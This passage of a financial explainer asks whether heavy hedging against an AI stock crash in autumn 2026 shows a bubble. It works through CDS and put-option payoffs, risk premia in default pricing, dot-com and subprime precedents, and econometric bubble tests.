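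Some investors thought the debt had become cheap enough to buy. Robert Cohen of DoubleLine Capital, a bond investment firm that had warned of an AI bubble, said prices now reflected the risks. Mark Clegg, a bond trader at Allspring Global Investments, was less sure. He said AI debt was selling at "Black Friday" discounts but that prices had not yet settled, according to Cailian Press. Buyers like Cohen help companies keep borrowing, though at high rates.

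### How did the hedges perform?

An investor who bought protection around October 23 had probably made money on it by late November, but the amount depended greatly on the company. The next table gives rough estimates, based on the spreads above and the earlier assumptions of a 40% recovery and a 4% interest rate.

| Protection on $10 million of debt | Paid by late November | Value in late November | Profit |
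|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $1.87 million | $2.72 million | $850,000 |
| Nvidia | $13,000 | $185,000 | $170,000 |
| Oracle | $920,000 | $1.02 million | $100,000 |

At Prior's lower spread of 1,314, the profit on CoreWeave would be about $430,000. The Oracle buyer did much worse than someone who had bought at the start of 2026 and made about $500,000 by October 19, because most of the rise in Oracle's spread came before the article.

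The Nvidia buyer made more than the Oracle buyer and paid very little upfront, but the protection was still a small hedge for a shareholder. If $10 million of Nvidia shares fell 20%, it would cover less than a tenth of the $2 million loss.

The table's estimates are for puts on 1,000 CoreWeave shares and use the Black-Scholes formula with a volatility of 90%. The shares were worth about $63 on October 14 and $55.16 on October 30, so the estimates assume a price of $58 on October 23. The shares were at $56.60 around November 13, according to InTickers' *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Stock Analysis*. By late November they had fallen to about $39, 48% below their price on October 13.

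| Puts on 1,000 CoreWeave shares | Cost on October 23 | Value in late November | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike price of $35, expiring in January 2028 | $7,500 | $10,800 | $3,300 |
| Strike price of $37.50, expiring on December 18, 2026 | $800 | $2,700 | $1,900 |

The shares lost $19,000, and the long-dated puts, which had a low strike price, made up for only about a sixth of that. If traders had come to expect volatility of 110%, the profit on the puts would have been about $6,000.

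The short-dated puts more than tripled in value, but their owner had to sell them in time, because they would expire worthless if CoreWeave's shares were still at $39 on December 18. The share price fell sharply again on December 4, which would have helped the owner.

A hedge on the whole market was less useful. In the first section's example, an investor paid $700,000 for puts that gave the right to sell $10 million of shares for $9 million. The Nasdaq fell by about 8% between October 29 and December 4, which would have reduced the shares' value to about $9.2 million. Because that was still above $9 million, the puts weren't yet worth using, though the investor could have resold them for something. An investor who instead sold all the shares on October 29 would have avoided the $800,000 loss without paying for protection.

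### Which hedge funds made money?

Volatility arbitrage funds did better in November than funds that bet on the economy or picked shares, according to Hedgeweek. These funds buy options that seem too cheap and sell similar ones that seem too expensive, while trying not to bet on whether prices will rise or fall.

The VIX, an index of the volatility implied by S&P 500 options, rose about 70% on November 5, KSL reports. It later reached its highest level since April 2025, then fell back in December.

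Nvidia's large moves help explain why dispersion trades also did well. In the week to November 13 it fell sharply while the indexes rose, and on November 23 it jumped by nearly a third. An option on Nvidia could gain much more from such moves than an option on the whole index.

Wide gaps between buying and selling prices made it harder to collect these profits on the worst days. If the CoreWeave put from the table is worth $10.80 a share but a dealer will pay only $9.80, an investor who paid $7.50 makes $2.30 a share instead of $3.30, almost a third less. Someone selling many puts could get an even lower price.

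### Was it a collapse?

Investors commonly call a fall of 10% from a recent peak a correction and a fall of 20% a bear market. By early December the Nasdaq was in a correction and chip shares had been through a bear market. CoreWeave's shares had lost about half their value in six weeks, even though its revenue was still growing quickly.

The wider market fell much less. On December 4 the S&P 500 was about 7% below its October record, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was 2% lower than on October 30. The Nasdaq closed less than 1% below its level of November 5, despite a month of bad news about Nvidia and OpenAI.

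The crash of internet shares was far worse. In 2000 the Nasdaq lost about a third of its value in five weeks, and by October 2002 it had fallen 78% from its peak. But that took two and a half years, with several strong recoveries, so two months into the AI sell-off, a similar fall is still possible.

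## Does heavy hedging show that AI is a bubble?

Heavy hedging shows that many investors wanted protection from an AI crash, but it is weak evidence that AI is a bubble. In its photo caption, Jacobin treats it as close to proof. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Investors, bond traders and insurers are paying to protect themselves from an AI crash.
2. People pay for such protection only if they think a crash is likely.
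3. People who back a belief with their own money are usually right.
4. Therefore, AI is probably a bubble.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the second and third steps, which the caption leaves out and which are both doubtful. The first step is largely true of investors and bond traders, though there is little evidence about insurers.

### What does buying protection reveal?

The best argument for Jacobin's view is that investors have to pay for protection, whereas commentators lose little if their predictions are wrong. In October 2026, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost a fund $322,000 a year. If the fund had no other stake in Oracle, it presumably thought a default, or at least a further rise in the spread, was more likely than the price implied.

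But anyone who judges AI by where people put their money should also count the optimists' money. The seller of that protection had more at stake than the buyer, and would lose $6 million if Oracle defaulted with a 40% recovery. Shareholders had money at stake too. Nvidia's shares were worth about $4.5 trillion in March 2026, according to Sarkar and Wells' *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026), while only $35 million of default protection on the company was outstanding in December 2025.

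A rising price of protection is better evidence of worry than heavy trading is, but it doesn't show why buyers wanted protection. According to EconoTimes, J.P. Morgan said a wider spread may reflect demand for hedges, new debt or uncertainty about financing, and doesn't by itself predict a default.

### How a 10% chance of a crash can justify a hedge

Suppose a university owns $10 million of AI shares. In a year it must pay a builder $8 million to finish a laboratory on which it has already spent $5 million. If it can't pay, it loses the $5 million. The university thinks AI shares have a 90% chance of rising by 20% and a 10% chance of falling by 40%. (These numbers are invented.)

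The university can buy the puts from the first section's example, which cost $700,000 and give it the right to sell the shares for $9 million. The table shows how much money the university has before it pays the builder, minus the $5 million it loses on the laboratory if it can't pay.

| Choice | Shares rise 20% | Shares fall 40% | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shares | $12.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.9 million |
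| Keep the shares and buy puts | $11.3 million | $8.3 million | $11.0 million |
| Sell half the shares | $11.0 million | $8.0 million | $10.7 million |
| Sell all the shares | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |

The university does best on average by buying the puts, even though it is quite optimistic about AI. At this price, they are worth buying if the university thinks the chance of a crash is above about 9%.

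An investor with the same shares and no laboratory would need to think the chance of a crash was above 23% to find the puts worth buying. At 10%, that investor would average $11.4 million without the puts and $11.0 million with them. An outsider who sees only the purchase can't tell which of these investors made it, so can't tell how likely the buyer thinks a crash is.

Many real hedgers are more like the university. A pension fund has to pay pensions, and a hedge fund has to repay its lenders. An employee of an AI company could lose their job and most of their savings in the same month.

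### Other reasons to buy protection

Some investors hedge because they have large gains to protect. They needn't be bearish to want insurance, as Jump Trading's president, Dave Olsen, said. The Jerusalem Post contrasts them with the investors in *The Big Short* who bet against mortgages before 2008. Rising prices can increase hedging, because a shareholder whose $1 million has become $5 million has more to lose.

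A bank may buy protection to lend more. Suppose it has reached its $500 million limit on exposure to Oracle, and Oracle wants another $200 million. The bank can insure $200 million of its existing loans for about $6.4 million a year and then make the new loan. Its purchase pushes up the price of protection, even though the bank has just increased its lending to an AI company. Zhao reports that Morgan Stanley expected more of this demand as banks managed their exposure to particular companies.

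New debt also creates demand for credit protection. Goldman Sachs forecast that hyperscalers would sell $420 billion of bonds in 2027 and raise about $300 billion more through project finance, which is borrowing to be repaid from a particular project's income. If lenders insured 2% of that debt, they would buy about $14 billion of protection, roughly the amount outstanding on Oracle in December 2025.

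Shareholders also push up the price of CDS when they buy them as a cheaper substitute for puts. Manish Kabra of Société Générale said hedging hyperscalers with puts was extremely difficult and costly, according to 赵.

Some buyers of protection may have no opinion about AI. If an Oracle bond yields 3.5% a year more than government debt and protection costs 3.2%, a trader can buy both and earn about 0.3% a year more than on government debt. The protection covers the loss if Oracle defaults. When Goldman's Miles McCarthy listed the buyers of AI protection, he included traders who exploit such price differences.

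All these explanations fit Meta better than CoreWeave. Meta is so profitable that much of the demand for protection on its debt probably came from people who didn't expect a default. But CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 16%. Lenders who thought the company was safe would have bought them, which would have brought the yield down.

Other hedging is hard to explain without fear of a wider crash. Alisha Pasi, a credit specialist at Goldman, reported in October that investors were buying protection on banks and insurers because they worried about how much those firms had invested in AI. A shareholder who just wanted a cheap hedge for Meta would have had little reason to buy that protection.

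### Why CDS prices overstate the chance of default

Oracle's CDS price in October implied a 24% chance of default. The true chance was probably much lower, because CDS sellers charge extra for bearing risk, on top of the losses they expect.

A seller of default protection charges more than its average loss because defaults tend to come together in recessions, when the seller's other investments are also losing money. If defaults were unrelated to each other, a seller that covered a thousand companies could predict its losses quite well and would need little extra reward.

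*Discussion of “The Bear’s lair”* (Collin-Dufresne, 2009), a set of slides for a conference on the mortgage crisis, shows how large this reward can be. Between 1970 and 2004, only 1.55% of companies rated Baa, near the bottom of investment grade, defaulted within four years. Lenders recovered about 45% of what ordinary unsecured bonds promised. A spread of only about 21 basis points would therefore cover the average loss. Collin-Dufresne's model, which includes a typical reward for risk, gives a spread of about 60 basis points.

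The model implies this relationship between the true chance of default and the one that prices imply:

implied chance = N(N⁻¹(true chance) + θ√T)

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability, and N⁻¹ reverses it. T is the number of years. θ is the Sharpe ratio, the extra return investors get per unit of risk. Collin-Dufresne puts it at around 0.22 for the assets of a typical Baa company.

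A Baa company's true chance of default over four years is 1.55%, and N⁻¹(1.55%) is −2.16. Adding 0.22 × √4 gives −1.72, and N(−1.72) is 4.3%. The price therefore implies a 4.3% chance of default, nearly three times the true one.

The next table applies the formula in reverse to spreads from October 2026.

| Company | Five-year chance of default implied by the price | Estimate without a typical reward for risk |
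|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 60% | 40% |
| Oracle | 24% | 11% |
| Meta | 9% | 3% |

These estimates are rough. The model assumes that a company can default only on the final date, and AI companies aren't typical Baa borrowers. Sellers might want a larger reward for insuring AI companies, because one AI crash could hurt all of those companies. If θ were 0.40, the estimate for Oracle would be only 5%.

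The reward for risk can also change quickly. If nervous sellers raised θ from 0.22 to 0.40 while Oracle's true chance of default stayed at 11%, the spread would rise from 322 basis points to about 560 by the same formulas.

Collin-Dufresne also notes that actual spreads on company debt have usually been higher than such models predict. Some of the difference may compensate investors for taxes or for holding bonds that are hard to sell.

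CoreWeave still looks very risky after the adjustment. But even if we knew its exact probability of default, that wouldn't be the same as the probability that AI is a bubble. A badly run company can fail in a sound industry, and shares can lose half their value without any company defaulting.

### What did hedge funds do in the dot-com bubble?

If investors' conduct reliably revealed bubbles, the best-informed investors should have been selling internet shares in 1999. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, checked whether they were, using the quarterly 13F filings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They chose the managers from lists published before 1998 to avoid picking only funds that had done well.

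The most expensive fifth of Nasdaq shares, measured by price relative to the companies' sales, quadrupled in value in about two years up to March 2000, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year.

These shares made up a larger part of the hedge funds' investments than of the market. The funds' exposure relative to the market peaked in September 1999, about six months before prices did. Brunnermeier and Nagel also examined their returns and found no sign that hedges missing from the filings had offset the funds' technology holdings.

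The funds made money by generally selling each company's shares before the price collapsed and moving into others that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. Tiger Management, the large manager with the least exposure to technology, had shut down before the bubble burst.

Someone who applied Jacobin's reasoning to hedge funds in September 1999 would have concluded that technology shares were reasonably priced. A professional may own shares that seem overpriced because selling a year early can be very costly. The study covers only one bubble and a fairly small group of managers, but it shows that investors' conduct can be a misleading sign of whether shares are overpriced.

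Some evidence also supports Jacobin's report. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) found that institutions sold technology shares broadly when prices began to fall in March 2000, while individuals bought even more. Hedge funds' heavy selling in late October 2026 resembles the institutions' selling. But in both cases the selling came as prices fell, so it would have given other investors little warning.

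Some investors acted early on a belief that AI was a bubble. Tangermann reports in *Terrified Investors Are Bracing for an AI Bubble “Reckoning”* that the investment firm GQG Partners sold the last of its Magnificent Seven shares by early November 2025. Its chair, Rajiv Jain, said it sold because the risk of an AI bubble blowing up was growing. A sale with a stated reason is better evidence of what an investor believed than an unexplained purchase of puts. But the Nasdaq set a record in October 2026, so GQG left at least 11 months before the peak. BlackRock's Helen Jewell, who also had clients' money at stake, said around the same time that there was no bubble.

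### Were hedgers right about mortgages?

The mortgage crisis is a better precedent for Jacobin's argument. Before 2008, investors could buy protection on indexes of securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. In February 2007, 19 months before Lehman Brothers failed, contracts on some of the lower-rated securities fell below 75% of face value. Many of those securities later became worthless.

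The contracts on the safest securities, rated AAA, are more controversial. *The Bear's Lair* (Stanton and Wallace, 2011) found that no reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults could justify the contracts' prices during the crisis. Collin-Dufresne, summarizing an earlier version, mentions default rates above 50% and recoveries below 10%. Price changes were only weakly related to how well borrowers were repaying the loans.

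Stanton and Wallace suggest that the firms selling protection were running short of capital. When few firms have the capital to sell insurance, its price can rise far above the losses it is expected to cover.

Saleuddin and Jansson (2021), in *Revisiting Subprime Pricing Irrationality During the Global Financial Crisis*, disagree that the prices were irrational. Using regressions, they found that conditions in the mortgage market explained a substantial part of the movements in index prices from 2007 to 2013. They also found that investors had been selective about what they sold, which suggests they weren't selling in a blind panic.

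These findings are compatible, because a price can fall whenever bad news arrives and still fall too far each time. Protection prices in 2007 and 2008 correctly reflected serious trouble in mortgages, but at the worst moments they may have greatly overstated the losses on the safest securities. AI protection prices could be similar, reflecting real danger at CoreWeave but a shortage of protection sellers for stronger companies.

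### Do CDS prices predict share prices?

Banks often learn about a borrower's problems before shareholders do, because borrowers send them unpublished financial accounts and ask them for help. If banks then buy protection against default, CDS prices may reflect information that share prices don't.

In *Insider trading in credit derivatives*, Acharya and Johnson (2007) tested whether credit default swap (CDS) prices contained information that the public did not already have, using share prices to measure what the public knew. They studied 79 US companies between 2001 and 2004. Rises in CDS spreads tended to come before falls in share prices, and the effect was stronger for companies that were in credit trouble or dealt with more banks.

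CoreWeave fits this description. It was heavily in debt, and its bonds had fallen a long way by mid-October 2026, before most of the fall in its shares. But the effect may be weaker now than it was in 2004. Gadgil (2024) argues in *Do Credit Default Swaps Still Lead?* that rules introduced after the financial crisis made CDS on single companies more expensive to trade, so investors have less reason to research them. He finds that their prices now contain less early information, while CDS index prices contain about as much as before.

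Even in Acharya and Johnson's study, CDS prices gave information about particular companies. A bank that knows CoreWeave's data centers are behind schedule doesn't necessarily know whether global demand for AI will be high enough in 2030.

### How much should hedging change someone's mind?

Heavy hedging is good evidence of a bubble only if it is much more common in bubbles than in other booms. Imagine 100 booms like this one, of which 40 are bubbles. Suppose heavy hedging appears in 36 of the 40 bubbles, but also in 36 of the 60 sound booms, because lenders insure new debt and shareholders protect their gains. Then half of the booms with heavy hedging are bubbles, so seeing heavy hedging should raise the estimated chance of a bubble from 40% to 50%.

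If heavy hedging appeared in only 12 of the 60 sound booms, the same person should raise their estimate to 75%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a sound boom funded by debt would also produce a lot of hedging, so the true effect is probably closer to the first case. Judging by the dot-com years, heavy hedging may also be less common in bubbles than this example assumes.

### Do share prices behave like a bubble?

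Several economists have looked for a bubble in share prices themselves. Their tests assume that a bubble has to keep growing. Suppose a share is worth $100 based on the company's future profits but costs $150, and investors want a 10% return. The extra $50 doesn't earn any profits, so they will pay it only if they expect it to grow to $55 next year and $60.50 the year after.

Economists therefore estimate an equation like this:

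price today = constant + δ × previous price + random change

If δ is 1, the price moves randomly, as share prices normally do. If δ is above 1, the price is explosive, meaning that each rise tends to lead to a larger one. For example, if δ were 1.03 a month, a gap above the normal price would double in about two years.

*Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) applied a standard version of this test to the Nasdaq and the Magnificent Seven, using data from January 2017 to January 2025, and found widespread bubbles.

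Sarkar and Wells think the standard test gives too many false alarms when prices are volatile. Their version allows volatility to change over time and uses different thresholds for the start and end of a bubble. When they checked it on the Nasdaq of the 1990s, it detected a bubble from April 1995 to September 2000.

In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that when companies adopt an important new technology, their expected profits can rise faster and faster for a while, and share prices should do the same. In simulations with a new technology and no bubble, the standard test for bubbles reported one in 93% to 100% of cases, when it should have done so in 5%.

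They tried to correct for this by using patents, productivity and investment in information technology to estimate what the Nasdaq should be worth. They fitted the relationship on data from 2006 to 2019, then tested the difference between actual and estimated prices for 2020 to 2025.

| Study | Nasdaq index in the AI boom | Individual companies |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | A bubble from December 2022 to January 2025 | Bubbles in all of the Magnificent Seven except Apple in the same period |
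| Sarkar and Wells | No bubble from 2020 to 2026 | Continuing bubbles in Alphabet, the chipmaker TSMC and Micron |
| Chen and colleagues | No bubble from 2020 to 2025 after the adjustment | Explosive prices only in Tesla and Apple after the adjustment |

The three studies disagree about the Nasdaq and almost every company. For example, Apple is the only Magnificent Seven company without a recent bubble in the first study, but one of only two with explosive prices in the last.

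Chen and colleagues' result looks the most reassuring for AI investors. They estimate that the Nasdaq was on average about 17% below what technology justified. But their method treats investment in technology as a sign of real value, and critics of the boom say that companies are investing too much. If excitement about AI leads companies to build useless data centers, the spending raises the estimate of what their shares should be worth. Chen and colleagues recognize this problem and say their result doesn't rule out speculation.

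Sarkar and Wells' result for individual companies is harder to dismiss. Their test flagged six of 12 companies in the years since 2022. Its threshold allows roughly a 10% chance of a false alarm for each company, so they would expect it to flag about one if there were no bubbles. But the shares tend to move together, so false alarms could come in groups.

Even a correct result may not help an investor much. For example, Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024, but its shares reached $147 in November 2024 and about $228 by the end of September 2026. The price had stopped growing explosively, but that didn't mean the shares had been too expensive.

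### Are investors expecting too much?

Another approach is to compare expected profits with what companies usually achieve. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, argued in June 2026 that surging profit forecasts were the clearest sign of a bubble. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’*, reports Lamont's calculation that since 1985 analysts have predicted average profit growth of about 13% a year for S&P 500 companies. Actual growth has been about 7%.

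A company that earns $1 billion a year would earn $1.84 billion after five years of 13% growth, but $1.40 billion after five years of 7% growth. An investor who believed the 13% forecast and paid the usual price for each dollar of profit would have overpaid by almost a third. But analysts have been too optimistic for four decades, including many years without a bubble. Their optimism is a warning about AI shares only to the extent that it is greater than usual now, or that investors believe it more than they used to.

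Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, doubt that any single test can settle whether AI is a bubble. They reviewed the evidence up to May 2026 and concluded that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. They were most concerned about highly valued private AI labs, barely profitable app companies and speculative data center projects. They thought revenue and high profit margins justified much of the value of the largest listed infrastructure companies.

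That view is more plausible than a single verdict on all of AI, and it fits the prices of protection, which were far higher for CoreWeave than for Nvidia. But it is a judgment based on many kinds of evidence, made before the falls of autumn 2026.

### Do steep price rises usually end in a crash?

In a 2019 study, Greenwood, Shleifer and You looked at sharp price rises in whole industries. According to Wang and Chen's summary, such rises make a crash more likely but don't necessarily lead to lower average returns.

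A crash can be likely even when the average return is positive, because some booms continue. Suppose that after a steep rise, an industry's shares are equally likely to fall by 40% or rise by 60%. The average return is 10%, despite the 50% chance of a crash.

An investor who expects a decent average return but also sees a risk of a large loss has a good reason to hedge without selling. Selling gives up the return, while doing nothing leaves the investor exposed to the loss. If AI in 2026 was a boom of this kind, heavy hedging was a sensible response to the risk of a crash, whether or not the shares were overpriced.

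### Why doesn't the fall in prices settle it?

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 made many hedges profitable, but it does not prove there was a bubble, because shares can fall sharply without having been in one.

Suppose a company will be worth $100 billion if its AI product succeeds and $20 billion if it fails, with equal chances. Ignoring any reward for risk, a fair price is $60 billion. Shares bought at that price would fall by two-thirds if the product failed, even though nobody had overpaid. Investors who valued the company at $90 billion would have paid far too much, but their shares would still rise by 11% if the product succeeded.

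A rise in interest rates can also cause a large fall in share prices. If a share is expected to pay $4 next year and 5% more each year after that, and investors want a 9% return, it is worth $4 / (9% − 5%), or $100. If rates rise and investors want 10% instead, it is worth $80, a fifth less, even though the company's prospects haven't changed.

Some of the autumn's falls came from news that investors couldn't have been sure of beforehand, such as the votes against data centers and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. OpenAI's missed revenue target is better evidence for a bubble, because it concerns whether customers will pay enough for AI. Even so, investing in OpenAI may have been a reasonable bet that went badly.

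To show that a price was too high, an economist has to estimate what it should have been. Wang and Chen point out that every test for a bubble therefore tests the method used to make that estimate as well. If a share looks too expensive, investors may have overvalued it, or the economist may have underestimated the company's future profits.

Those profits will eventually provide better evidence. If paying customers are using the full capacity of the data centers built in 2026 by 2031, and the debt on them has been repaid, many of the shares sold in autumn 2026 will turn out to have been cheap. The prices of early October will be much harder to defend if half of that capacity is unused.
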